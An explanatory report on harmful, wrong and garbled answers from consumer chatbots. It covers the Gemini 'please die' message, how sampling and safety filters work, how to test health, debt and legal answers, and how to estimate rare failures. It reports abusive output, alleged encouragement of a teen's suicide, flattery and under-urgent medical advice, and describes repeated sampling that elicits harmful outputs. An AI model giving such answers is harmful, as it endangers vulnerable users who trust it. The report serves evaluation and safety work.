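# Harmful and nonsensical answers from consumer chatbots: why safety filters miss them and how to catch them before users do

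## How a chatbot produces an answer and where safety filters act

Consumer chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer questions from the public in ordinary language. Each one uses a large language model ("model" from here on), a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token according to probabilities learned from data. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Companies put their models through safety training, which makes harmful answers less likely. Many also add safety filters, which are separate classifiers that score a user's message or the model's answer and can block it. Some abusive, dangerous, wrong or garbled answers still reach users. These answers matter most when the user has asked about an illness, a debt, a court date or feelings of despair.

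### The Gemini case of November 2024

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* records a well-known example from 13 November 2024. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was getting homework help from Gemini on the problems of ageing adults. Gemini answered several harmless questions normally before it produced an abusive message. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that this happened after Reddy raised the subject of parentless households in the United States. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the message was addressed to "you, human", described him as a burden on society and a waste of resources, and ended with "Please die. Please."

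Google told CBS News that models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It said the response violated company policy and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. In a second statement, posted on X and quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was disabling further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated. Benzinga later reported that the investigation had confirmed the incident was isolated, but that Google could not rule out a malicious attempt to provoke the chatbot. Reddy says he did nothing to provoke it. Google did not answer when CBS News asked whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

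Google says that Gemini has filters against disrespectful, violent and dangerous content, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, in the version online two months earlier, already ruled out answers that encourage dangerous activities. In the statements that these outlets quoted, Google did not say whether a filter had passed the message or had never run on it, what it changed afterwards, or how it established that no other user had received something similar. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, suggested to Information Age that the model had picked up the negative theme of the conversation, which is plausible but is an outsider's guess.

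Google has long since replaced the model involved, so the case is not a guide to how Gemini behaves today. But it shows that a product with both safety training and filters can still give an abusive answer to a harmless question.

### How a model writes an answer

Software first cuts the conversation so far into tokens. From these the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

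$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the output is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line. Each token occupies a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the dart is equally likely to land anywhere. The token it hits comes next in the answer. The model then computes new probabilities from the extended text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The random choice of each token is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

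Temperature changes how likely each token is to be drawn. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 85%, 15% and 0.02%, so the rarest token goes from one draw in 100 to one in roughly 5,700. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Aboulalaâ explains that this produces flat text that tends to fall into repetitive loops. The answer can still be bad, because the most probable token can be the wrong one.

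Because the exponential in the formula is never zero, every token keeps some probability at every step, however badly it fits. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this as a "tail risk" of nonsensical tokens. In Aboulalaâ's example, the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so an answer of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one of them. A single odd token can derail the rest of the answer, because the model computes all later probabilities from text that includes it.

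Products deal with this by cutting off the tail before drawing a token. The most common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, usually 90% to 95%, and discards the rest. This removes most stray tokens, but unlikely answers can still get through. Suppose an answer takes a token with a probability of 10% five times in a row. Each of these tokens survives a 95% cut-off, because the more probable tokens can add up to at most 90%, yet the chance of drawing all five is only about one in 100,000. If those five tokens begin an insult, the rest may follow easily, because hostile text makes more hostile text likely. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Reddy's conversation.

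Safety training works on the same probabilities. It makes harmful continuations less likely, often far less likely, but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much a model's refusals vary by chance. He sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models, using four temperatures and five starting points for the random number generator. A language model acting as a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 tries.

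Some of that variation comes from the judge. Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistent grading. His models were also far smaller than those in consumer products, had no filters around them, and faced openly harmful requests, so his percentages should not be applied to someone asking about a rash. Still, asking a question once shows only one of the answers a chatbot might give, and a good answer does not rule out a bad one later. A more useful measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given question produces a given kind of bad answer when asked once.

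### From the message to the screen

A user might tell a chatbot late on a Saturday that they have taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks and their stools have turned black, then ask whether this can wait until Monday. Black stools after taking painkillers like ibuprofen can mean bleeding in the stomach, so the chatbot should tell the user to get medical help straight away. Products handle such messages differently, and companies publish only some of the details, but a message typically goes through six stages.

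An input filter scores the user's message before the chatbot writes an answer. It can stop a request for bomb-making instructions or flag a mention of suicide. It cannot check the answer, and nothing in a polite question about ibuprofen or in Reddy's homework questions would trigger it.

The system instructions come next. The company places this text ahead of the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. It might include an instruction to recommend urgent care when symptoms sound serious. The model conditions on this text as it does on the rest of the conversation, so the instruction makes the intended answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

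The safety-trained model then writes the answer from the instructions and the conversation, which together cannot exceed a maximum length. It cannot examine the patient and lacks any information the person left out. Safety work on the model starts well before this step, and Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes removing material from the training data that is likely to produce answers against its policies. Even so, Google calls it "challenging" to get models to give the intended kind of response consistently. If the model answered the ibuprofen question many times, most answers might be "go now", while a few might blame something the person ate and suggest waiting.

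An output filter scores what the model has written. This stage is best able to catch a message like the one Reddy received, because the wording itself is abusive. A filter trained to recognise threats, slurs and mentions of self-harm gives a low score to the advice to wait until Monday, because that answer is polite and contains none of them. A filter that receives only the latest answer also lacks the earlier messages that might make that answer dangerous.

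Two things can go wrong when the answer is displayed. Many products show the answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may have read the worst part before a filter blocks the rest. A software fault after the filter can also corrupt text that was fine when the filter scored it.

Later review is the only stage with access to the whole conversation and, sometimes, to what happened next. Reviewers work from user complaints, ratings and samples of past conversations. Their review comes too late to help the person concerned, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem. Reddy's exchange became public because his sister posted it on Reddit. A person who took the advice to wait until Monday would probably not know there was anything to report.

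### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A filter usually gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks those that score at or above a threshold the company picks. The filter's recall is the share of harmful texts it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks.

Imagine 10,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful and 9,990 harmless. The figures below are invented for illustration.

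| Threshold | Harmful answers blocked | Recall | Harmless answers blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 100 of 9,990 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 500 of 9,990 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 blocks two more harmful answers, but it also blocks 400 more harmless ones. Many of the people denied those harmless answers are probably asking about overdoses, self-harm or abuse for good reasons, since the answers share vocabulary with harmful ones. Even at 0.8, only 7 of the 107 blocked answers are harmful, because harmful answers are rare.

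Recall also depends on what counts as harmful. If the 10 answers in the example are all threats and insults, a recall of 90% doesn't show how well the filter catches wrong doses. A recall figure means little unless the company also states which harms it covers and what test material was used.

### Four kinds of failure

Filters are best suited to abusive or dangerous text, such as insults, encouragement to self-harm and instructions for a dangerous act, because the harm is usually visible in the answer itself. The Gemini message belongs in this category too, although Google called it "non-sensical", which suggests a jumble. The message was grammatical, stayed on one theme and addressed the reader directly, so an engineer looking for jumbled text would have missed it.

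Confident errors are harder to catch because the wrong answer is fluent and polite. Aboulalaâ points out that the basic training objective doesn't refer to the world. The model learns which text is typical, so a high probability means that text is typical rather than correct. CBS News recalls that earlier in 2024, Google's AI recommended eating "at least one small rock per day" for vitamins and minerals. Most people would recognize that advice as absurd, but a wrong filing deadline or a missed drug interaction looks like good advice, and finding the error requires comparing the answer with what a competent professional would have said.

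Some harm builds up over a conversation. A chatbot may agree with a frightened or deluded person twenty times, a little more warmly each time, without giving any single reply that a reviewer would block. The mother of a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. Whether or not that claim is true, a test that grades one answer to one question cannot detect gradual harm, so testers have to run and grade whole conversations.

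Garbled text includes word salad, endless repetition, sudden changes of language and answers that break off into symbols. An unlucky draw when the model randomly selects its next word can cause it. So can a fault in the software that runs the model, which may affect thousands of users at once. A harm filter may well give garbled text a low score because it contains nothing recognisably harmful. Catching it requires checks on the text's form and on the software itself.

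### Sensitive consumer tasks

A sensitive consumer task is a request from a member of the public where a bad answer can harm someone's health, finances, legal standing or safety. Health is the largest category with good figures. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that, in June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Other polls found similar rates. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) put use over the past year at 32%, and a Gallup poll in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) found that about a quarter had used AI tools in the past 30 days.

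In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. Seven in ten of the health conversations were outside normal clinic hours, when a doctor is harder to reach for a second opinion. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million people a week. At 40 million people a day, a failure in one answer per 100,000 would reach about 400 people daily, even if each person asked only one question.

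Distress is a smaller but substantial category. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support, and 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI tools in the past year, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*.

The best recent figures on chatbot use for law and money are British. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 16.3% of those 1,428 had asked a chatbot for help. The conversations they shared included ones about evictions, dismissals and debt collection. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people for the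 Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16% used AI for personal finance. Among the small minority who had looked for debt advice, nearly half had used AI. The survey also asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Only 40% knew that there is no formal route to redress, and 41% of those already using AI for their finances picked a route that does not exist.

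Companies do warn people. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on its answers as medical, legal or financial advice. Many people appear to ask anyway, and 95% of the health users in Pew Research Center's June survey found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who need to ask often can't spot an error that is stated confidently.

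## Testing answers to health, money and legal questions

Testers measure how often a chatbot's answers are wrong by asking it questions and having experts mark the replies. The error rate they find depends heavily on their method. In 2026, two research teams gave chatbots the same medical emergencies and reported failure rates between 17% and 52%. The rates varied partly because the teams asked for the answers in different forms.

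### Choosing the questions

Exam questions are easy to obtain but make a poor test, because their writers have already picked out the facts that matter. People with a health or legal problem often don't know which facts those are. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests skip the step of identifying these facts. Its small trial used four conversations written by doctors. Each opens with an incomplete, misspelled message that looks harmless, and the danger becomes clear only over later messages.

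Four conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but the same pattern can be used to test other subjects. A tenant might first write "landlord wants me out what can i do" and mention only in the third message that the court hearing is on Thursday. A chatbot that describes tenants' rights in general and never asks about dates fails this test, even if everything it writes is true.

The best wording for test questions comes from real users, through complaints, advice charities or conversations that people have agreed to share, like those about evictions and debt collection that JUSTICE gathered. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI built HealthBench, its test of health answers, from 5,000 artificial conversations based on types of situation that 262 physicians listed. Language models can also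 rewrite formal cases in a patient's voice, but experts have to check the results. When Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 60 medical cases for *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a doctor found that eight rewrites had changed the urgency or the content.

Legal and financial test questions also need to specify a place and a date, because court deadlines differ between countries and tax allowances change from year to year. But some questions should leave out the country, as users often do, to test whether the chatbot asks for it.

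Testers should word each case in several ways and ask each version more than once, since replies vary by chance. They should also report results for ordinary questions separately from results for questions designed to mislead the chatbot, because a combined rate mostly reflects how many trick questions the testers included.

### Writing the marking guide

Experts should write the marking guide before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because otherwise they may lower the standard to fit those answers. For each question, the guide lists what a good answer must contain, what it must not contain, and which alternatives are acceptable. A debt adviser should write the guide for debt questions, and a housing lawyer should write the one for eviction questions.

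*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. Five reviewers marked all 300 answers. For each question, their marking guide listed six elements drawn from clinical guidelines. The reviewers gave separate marks for safety, for accuracy and for whether a patient could act on the advice.

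The guide has to cover omissions as well as false statements. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, the reviewers found no harmful advice and no direct contradiction of guidelines in 100 answers from five chatbots, so a marker who looked only for false or dangerous statements would have passed every answer. But average marks for agreement with the guidelines ranged from 2.63 out of 3 for ChatGPT to 1.49 for Gemini, and Gemini was one of two chatbots that left out more of the key information.

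Experts don't always agree on the right answer, so at least two should set it independently. A common measure of their agreement is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $p_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the experts always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Three members of Ramaswamy's team independently judged how urgently each of 60 imagined patients needed care, with a kappa of 0.90. That is very high, but they used guidelines that one of them had compiled. Agreement was lower in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, in which Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 outside clinicians to rate psychiatric cases from a summary alone. Pairs of clinicians agreed 63% of the time, for a kappa of 0.50.

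Where competent experts differ, the guide should accept either answer. Otherwise the test will count some reasonable answers as errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for half of their 60 cases, accepting two neighbouring levels of urgency.

### Weighting errors by harm

A plain accuracy score treats a misspelled drug name and a missed heart attack as one error each. To correct for this, the experts can sort errors by the harm likely to follow if the user acts on the answer, and give each level a weight. The average harm score over $n$ answers is then

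$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the worst error in answer $i$, or zero if it has none.

Suppose a minor error weighs 1 and a serious one, which could ruin someone's health or make them lose their home, weighs 100. Chatbots A and B each give 100 answers. A makes a minor error in 20 of them, while B makes a minor error in three and a serious one in two. B is more accurate, at 95% against 80%, but its harm score, the average error weight per answer, is (3 + 200)/100 = 2.03, about ten times A's score of 0.20.

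The weights are a matter of judgement and can decide the result. In this example, B scores better if a serious error counts for less than 8.5 minor ones. A company should publish the number of errors at each level alongside the weighted score, so that readers can apply their own weights. It should also give excessive caution a weight, because sending a healthy person to hospital wastes their time and perhaps their money, and people who repeatedly get such advice may stop taking it seriously.

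### Marking an answer that leaves out the deadline

Suppose a user in Manchester tells a chatbot that a court claim for a £2,400 credit card debt arrived ten days ago. They think the amount is too high and ask what to do. The chatbot gives a calm, well-organised answer that tells them to ask the lender for a full statement, explain in writing which charges look wrong, draw up a budget, offer a monthly payment and contact a free debt charity.

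The answer's advice is sensible, but it never mentions the court. In England and Wales, a defendant normally has 14 days from receiving the details of a claim to respond to the court, or 28 if they first send an acknowledgement. If they miss the deadline, the lender can ask for judgment without a hearing, and the judgment can damage the defendant's credit record for six years.

| What the guide requires | Marks available | Marks given |
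|---|---|---|
| Get a full statement from the lender | 1 | 1 |
| Explain how to challenge the disputed charges | 1 | 1 |
| Work out what is affordable | 1 | 1 |
| Offer repayments at that level | 1 | 1 |
| Contact a free debt adviser | 1 | 1 |
| Respond to the court before the deadline | 1, and essential | 0 |

The answer scores five out of six, or 83%, when every item counts equally. It fails with a serious error under a guide weighted by harm, because the missing item determines whether the user loses by default. The correct advice adds to the danger, since a user who spends the next week writing to the lender may believe they have dealt with the claim.

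The guide should settle in advance whether a referral can make up for missing information. The sensible rule is that it can't when the user needs the information within days. The debt charity would probably have pointed out the deadline, but only if the user got through in time. Without a rule, two careful markers can give the same answer a pass and a serious fail.

### Marking blind

Markers should not know which chatbot or version wrote an answer, because they may go easier on a product they like or one their employer sells. The organisers can remove names, put all answers into the same plain format and shuffle them. Two people then mark each answer without seeing each other's marks.

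For large tests, companies often use another language model as the judge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested this method by having two models sort chatbots' free-text advice into four levels of urgency. The two models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. The researchers then gave a doctor 24 answers, deliberately including many hard ones, without showing the models' labels. The doctor's label matched both models' labels on only four of the 23 answers that could be compared.

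That disagreement was mainly with the official answer key and had little to do with misreading. For each of 15 contested answers, the researchers asked the doctor separately what the chatbot had literally recommended and what the right advice would have been. The doctor agreed with at least one judge about what the chatbot had recommended in all 15 cases, but the doctor's own advice fell within the key in only six. The check was small and relied on one doctor, but it supports asking markers the two questions separately, so that a company can tell whether to fix its judge or its marking guide.

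### Questions that invite misinformation

The best-known recent audit of chatbots' health answers appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes its design. In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) the same 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 responses.

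In a study led by Nicholas Tiller, 49.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions were judged problematic, HealthDay (2026) reported. About 30% (roughly 75 responses) were somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 responses) were highly problematic. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that following the worst advice "would more than likely cause somebody harm". The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, according to TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, and none reliably produced a fully accurate list of references.

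The researchers used both closed questions, which have a definite answer (does vitamin D prevent cancer?), and open ones, which leave the chatbot to decide what to include (which supplements are best for cancer?). Open questions leave more room for error, because the chatbot may list supplements as if some of them worked. The answers are also harder to grade, because markers have to decide which omissions matter. A test should therefore include both kinds of question and report their results separately.

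The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and wrote questions that pushed the chatbots towards it, a method that Patient Safety Learning (2026) describes as "adversarial-like", so these rates do not mean that half of all health answers are bad. Asking how long to rest a sprained ankle does not put the same pressure on a chatbot. The versions tested are also nearly two years old. The audit does show that, under this pressure, the chatbots seldom declined to answer and often went along with the false premise. Real users sometimes apply similar pressure without meaning to, for instance when they have just watched a video about a miracle diet.

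Patients' real questions give a better idea of ordinary use. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put patients' requests for medical advice to four chatbots. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%. These rates are lower than the BMJ Open figures but still high. The two studies used different models and different markers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of leading questions. Neither study can replace a test of debt or tenancy answers, which contain different kinds of errors.

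### Testing people as well as the chatbot

A good answer helps only if the user gives the chatbot the right facts and understands the reply. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this, published in Nature Medicine. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google. Everyone had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP.

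The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people using them, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. One of the researchers, a GP writing in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, says chatbot users were less likely than the control group to name the right condition.

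A company that tested only diagnosis would have reported a score of 95%. Even when given all the facts, the models did much worse at recommending what the patient should do, and that advice matters more to a person at home.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong, and saw that users often left out important facts. In one case, described in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, someone reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their location, severity and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. About half of the mistakes seemed to start with missing information like this.

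Other failures came from the models, which sometimes gave false information, including an emergency phone number with too few digits. Small changes in wording could also reverse their advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, and the one who called it "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

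Sometimes the chatbot mentioned the right condition but the user missed or forgot it, often because the same reply mixed good and bad suggestions. Someone marking the transcript might well pass such an answer, so testers should also ask people what they would now do, and mark their responses. The same design would work for debt. Testers would give participants a realistic court letter and a chatbot, then ask what they would send, to whom and by what date.

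The trial has limits. Its participants were not ill, and people may describe their own pain more fully than pain they have read about. OpenAI told The New York Times, whose article CNA republished, that it had retired the model tested and that its newer models are significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions directly addresses one cause of the failures, but only another trial with people could show whether the newer models lead them to better decisions.

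### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it contained a remark that might sway the answer, such as a false reassurance. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in all. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now.

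Among cases with one correct answer, the chatbot did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within two days. It was right for only 35% of patients who could safely stay at home, and was too cautious with the rest. In emergencies, it was right in 48% of cases and gave advice that was not urgent enough in the other 52%.

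The last figure, 52%, made headlines, but all 64 emergency responses behind it came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The case-by-case results from Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), the chatbot got all 128 responses right. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that changing details that barely affect the answer does not produce 960 separate tests. The 52% is therefore a failure rate for two difficult cases and weak evidence about emergencies in general.

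In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, 3% of answers shifted without the swaying remark and 13% shifted with it. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. The chatbot's stated confidence was almost no help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the link between confidence and correctness disappeared once the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

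OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Digital Health Insights, the company said it had designed the product for conversations in which users add details in response to questions, but the test had allowed only one message and no questions. The researchers answered that their messages were clear and complete, so real patients, who leave things out, were unlikely to get better advice.

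Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested part of this dispute by giving the same 60 cases to six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table shows how often advice for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases was rated not urgent enough.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
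| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as a failure was rated C, one level too low. Many told the patient to be seen the same day, but to go straight to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The judges had to give each answer a single letter, and they chose C for these. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended in this way on something the patient still had to check or report. The doctor who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy's team regards the patient's readings as a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

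OpenAI's objection to the method is therefore reasonable, because a test that forbids questions can't show what a chatbot would do after asking them. But the researchers' concern about missing details remains, because the rewritten messages in the second study kept every fact from the originals, and much went wrong in the Bean trial when users left facts out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations in which testers write the patient's replies in advance, so that the chatbot can ask questions and every model gets the same answers. Testers could do the same for legal problems by revealing the date on the court letter only if the chatbot asks for it.

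### Why a safety filter passes these answers

In one of the asthma cases, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and had low blood oxygen. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and wrote that "it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the correct answer in the marking guide was to go to the emergency department.

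Like the advice to wait until Monday with black stools, this answer contains nothing that a filter for abusive or dangerous text would flag. A correct answer would discuss the same symptoms in the same tone and differ mainly in telling the patient to seek care immediately. This answer might also be good advice for someone with a milder attack. Whether it is harmful depends on the patient's readings and on medical knowledge, which a filter that scores wording does not use.

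If right and wrong answers about asthma get similar scores, lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. To stop half of the wrong answers, the company would have to block about half of the right ones. The answer about the court claim is even harder to catch, because every sentence in it is correct and the filter would have to detect that one is missing.

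## Estimating how often rare harmful answers occur

A test of a few thousand answers can show that a chatbot often misjudges asthma attacks, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will still happen once the public uses a model. To estimate such rates before release, testers need either very many answers or a way to learn more from each one.

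### From a failure rate to a number of failures

If each answer fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

because $1-p$ is the chance that one answer is fine and $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them are. Suppose a chatbot fails once in a million answers and gives a million answers a day. The expected number of failures is $np$, or one a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%, because some days bring two or three failures and 37% of days bring none. Over a week, the chance rises to 99.9%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same rate and volume to explain why very small probabilities matter.

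For a large product, the expected number of failures at each level of harm is more useful than the chance of at least one failure. That chance passes 99% once the expected number reaches five, so a company expecting five failures a day and one expecting 5,000 would both report near certainty.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester checks $n$ answers and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to limit it is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

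$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 3,000 clean answers rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 1 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to a chatbot that gives 40 million answers a day.

| Clean answers in the test | Upper bound per 100,000 answers | Failures a day at that bound |
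|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.1 | 40 |

Finding even one failure loosens the bound to about $4.7/n$, which for 3,000 answers is 158 per 100,000.

The rule holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what users ask, and companies usually choose them some other way. The answers must also be independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 30 questions. Similarly, the 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health test came from 30 scenarios. The markers also have to recognise every failure, because if they catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The same arithmetic applies when a company audits a sample of live conversations.

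Measuring a rate takes many more answers than putting a ceiling on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work out the number for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error one-tenth that size:

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard error. A doctor who marked one answer a minute would need nearly a hundred years of full-time work to get through 10 million.

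### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The overall failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities of all the questions users ask. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every question fails once in 100,000 tries, or that one question in 1,000 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail. The second pattern is easier to fix, because a tester who asks one of the weak questions a few hundred times will probably see it fail.

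Kim and colleagues found that ordinary errors were strongly concentrated. They took school maths problems and swapped the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, about 82% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35. A chatbot might make similarly concentrated errors about one medicine or one type of court form, and every user who asked about it would face a much higher risk than the average user.

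Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 openly harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. For each request, they took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random answers. A judge scored them all. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

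| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when tested on one answer per request, but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers per request. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to only one of the 313 requests in the single-answer test, but to 56 of them with repeated sampling.

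The right-hand column counts a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries the same as one that succeeds half the time. Small errors by the judge can also greatly inflate it. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than this, since wrongly flagging about one safe answer in 50,000 would be enough to produce that figure. But its error rate could be higher on models that phrase their refusals differently.

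The researchers also tried harmless but leading questions, which are closer to what a consumer might ask. One was about the mating habits of an octopus that does not exist. One answer from Llama-3.1-8B was that it could find no information, while another gave the animal a habitat and the Latin name of a real octopus. The researchers used only 20 such questions to test for invented facts and 20 for flattery, and chose them because they tend to cause these faults, so the results don't show how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

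### How rewording changes the risk

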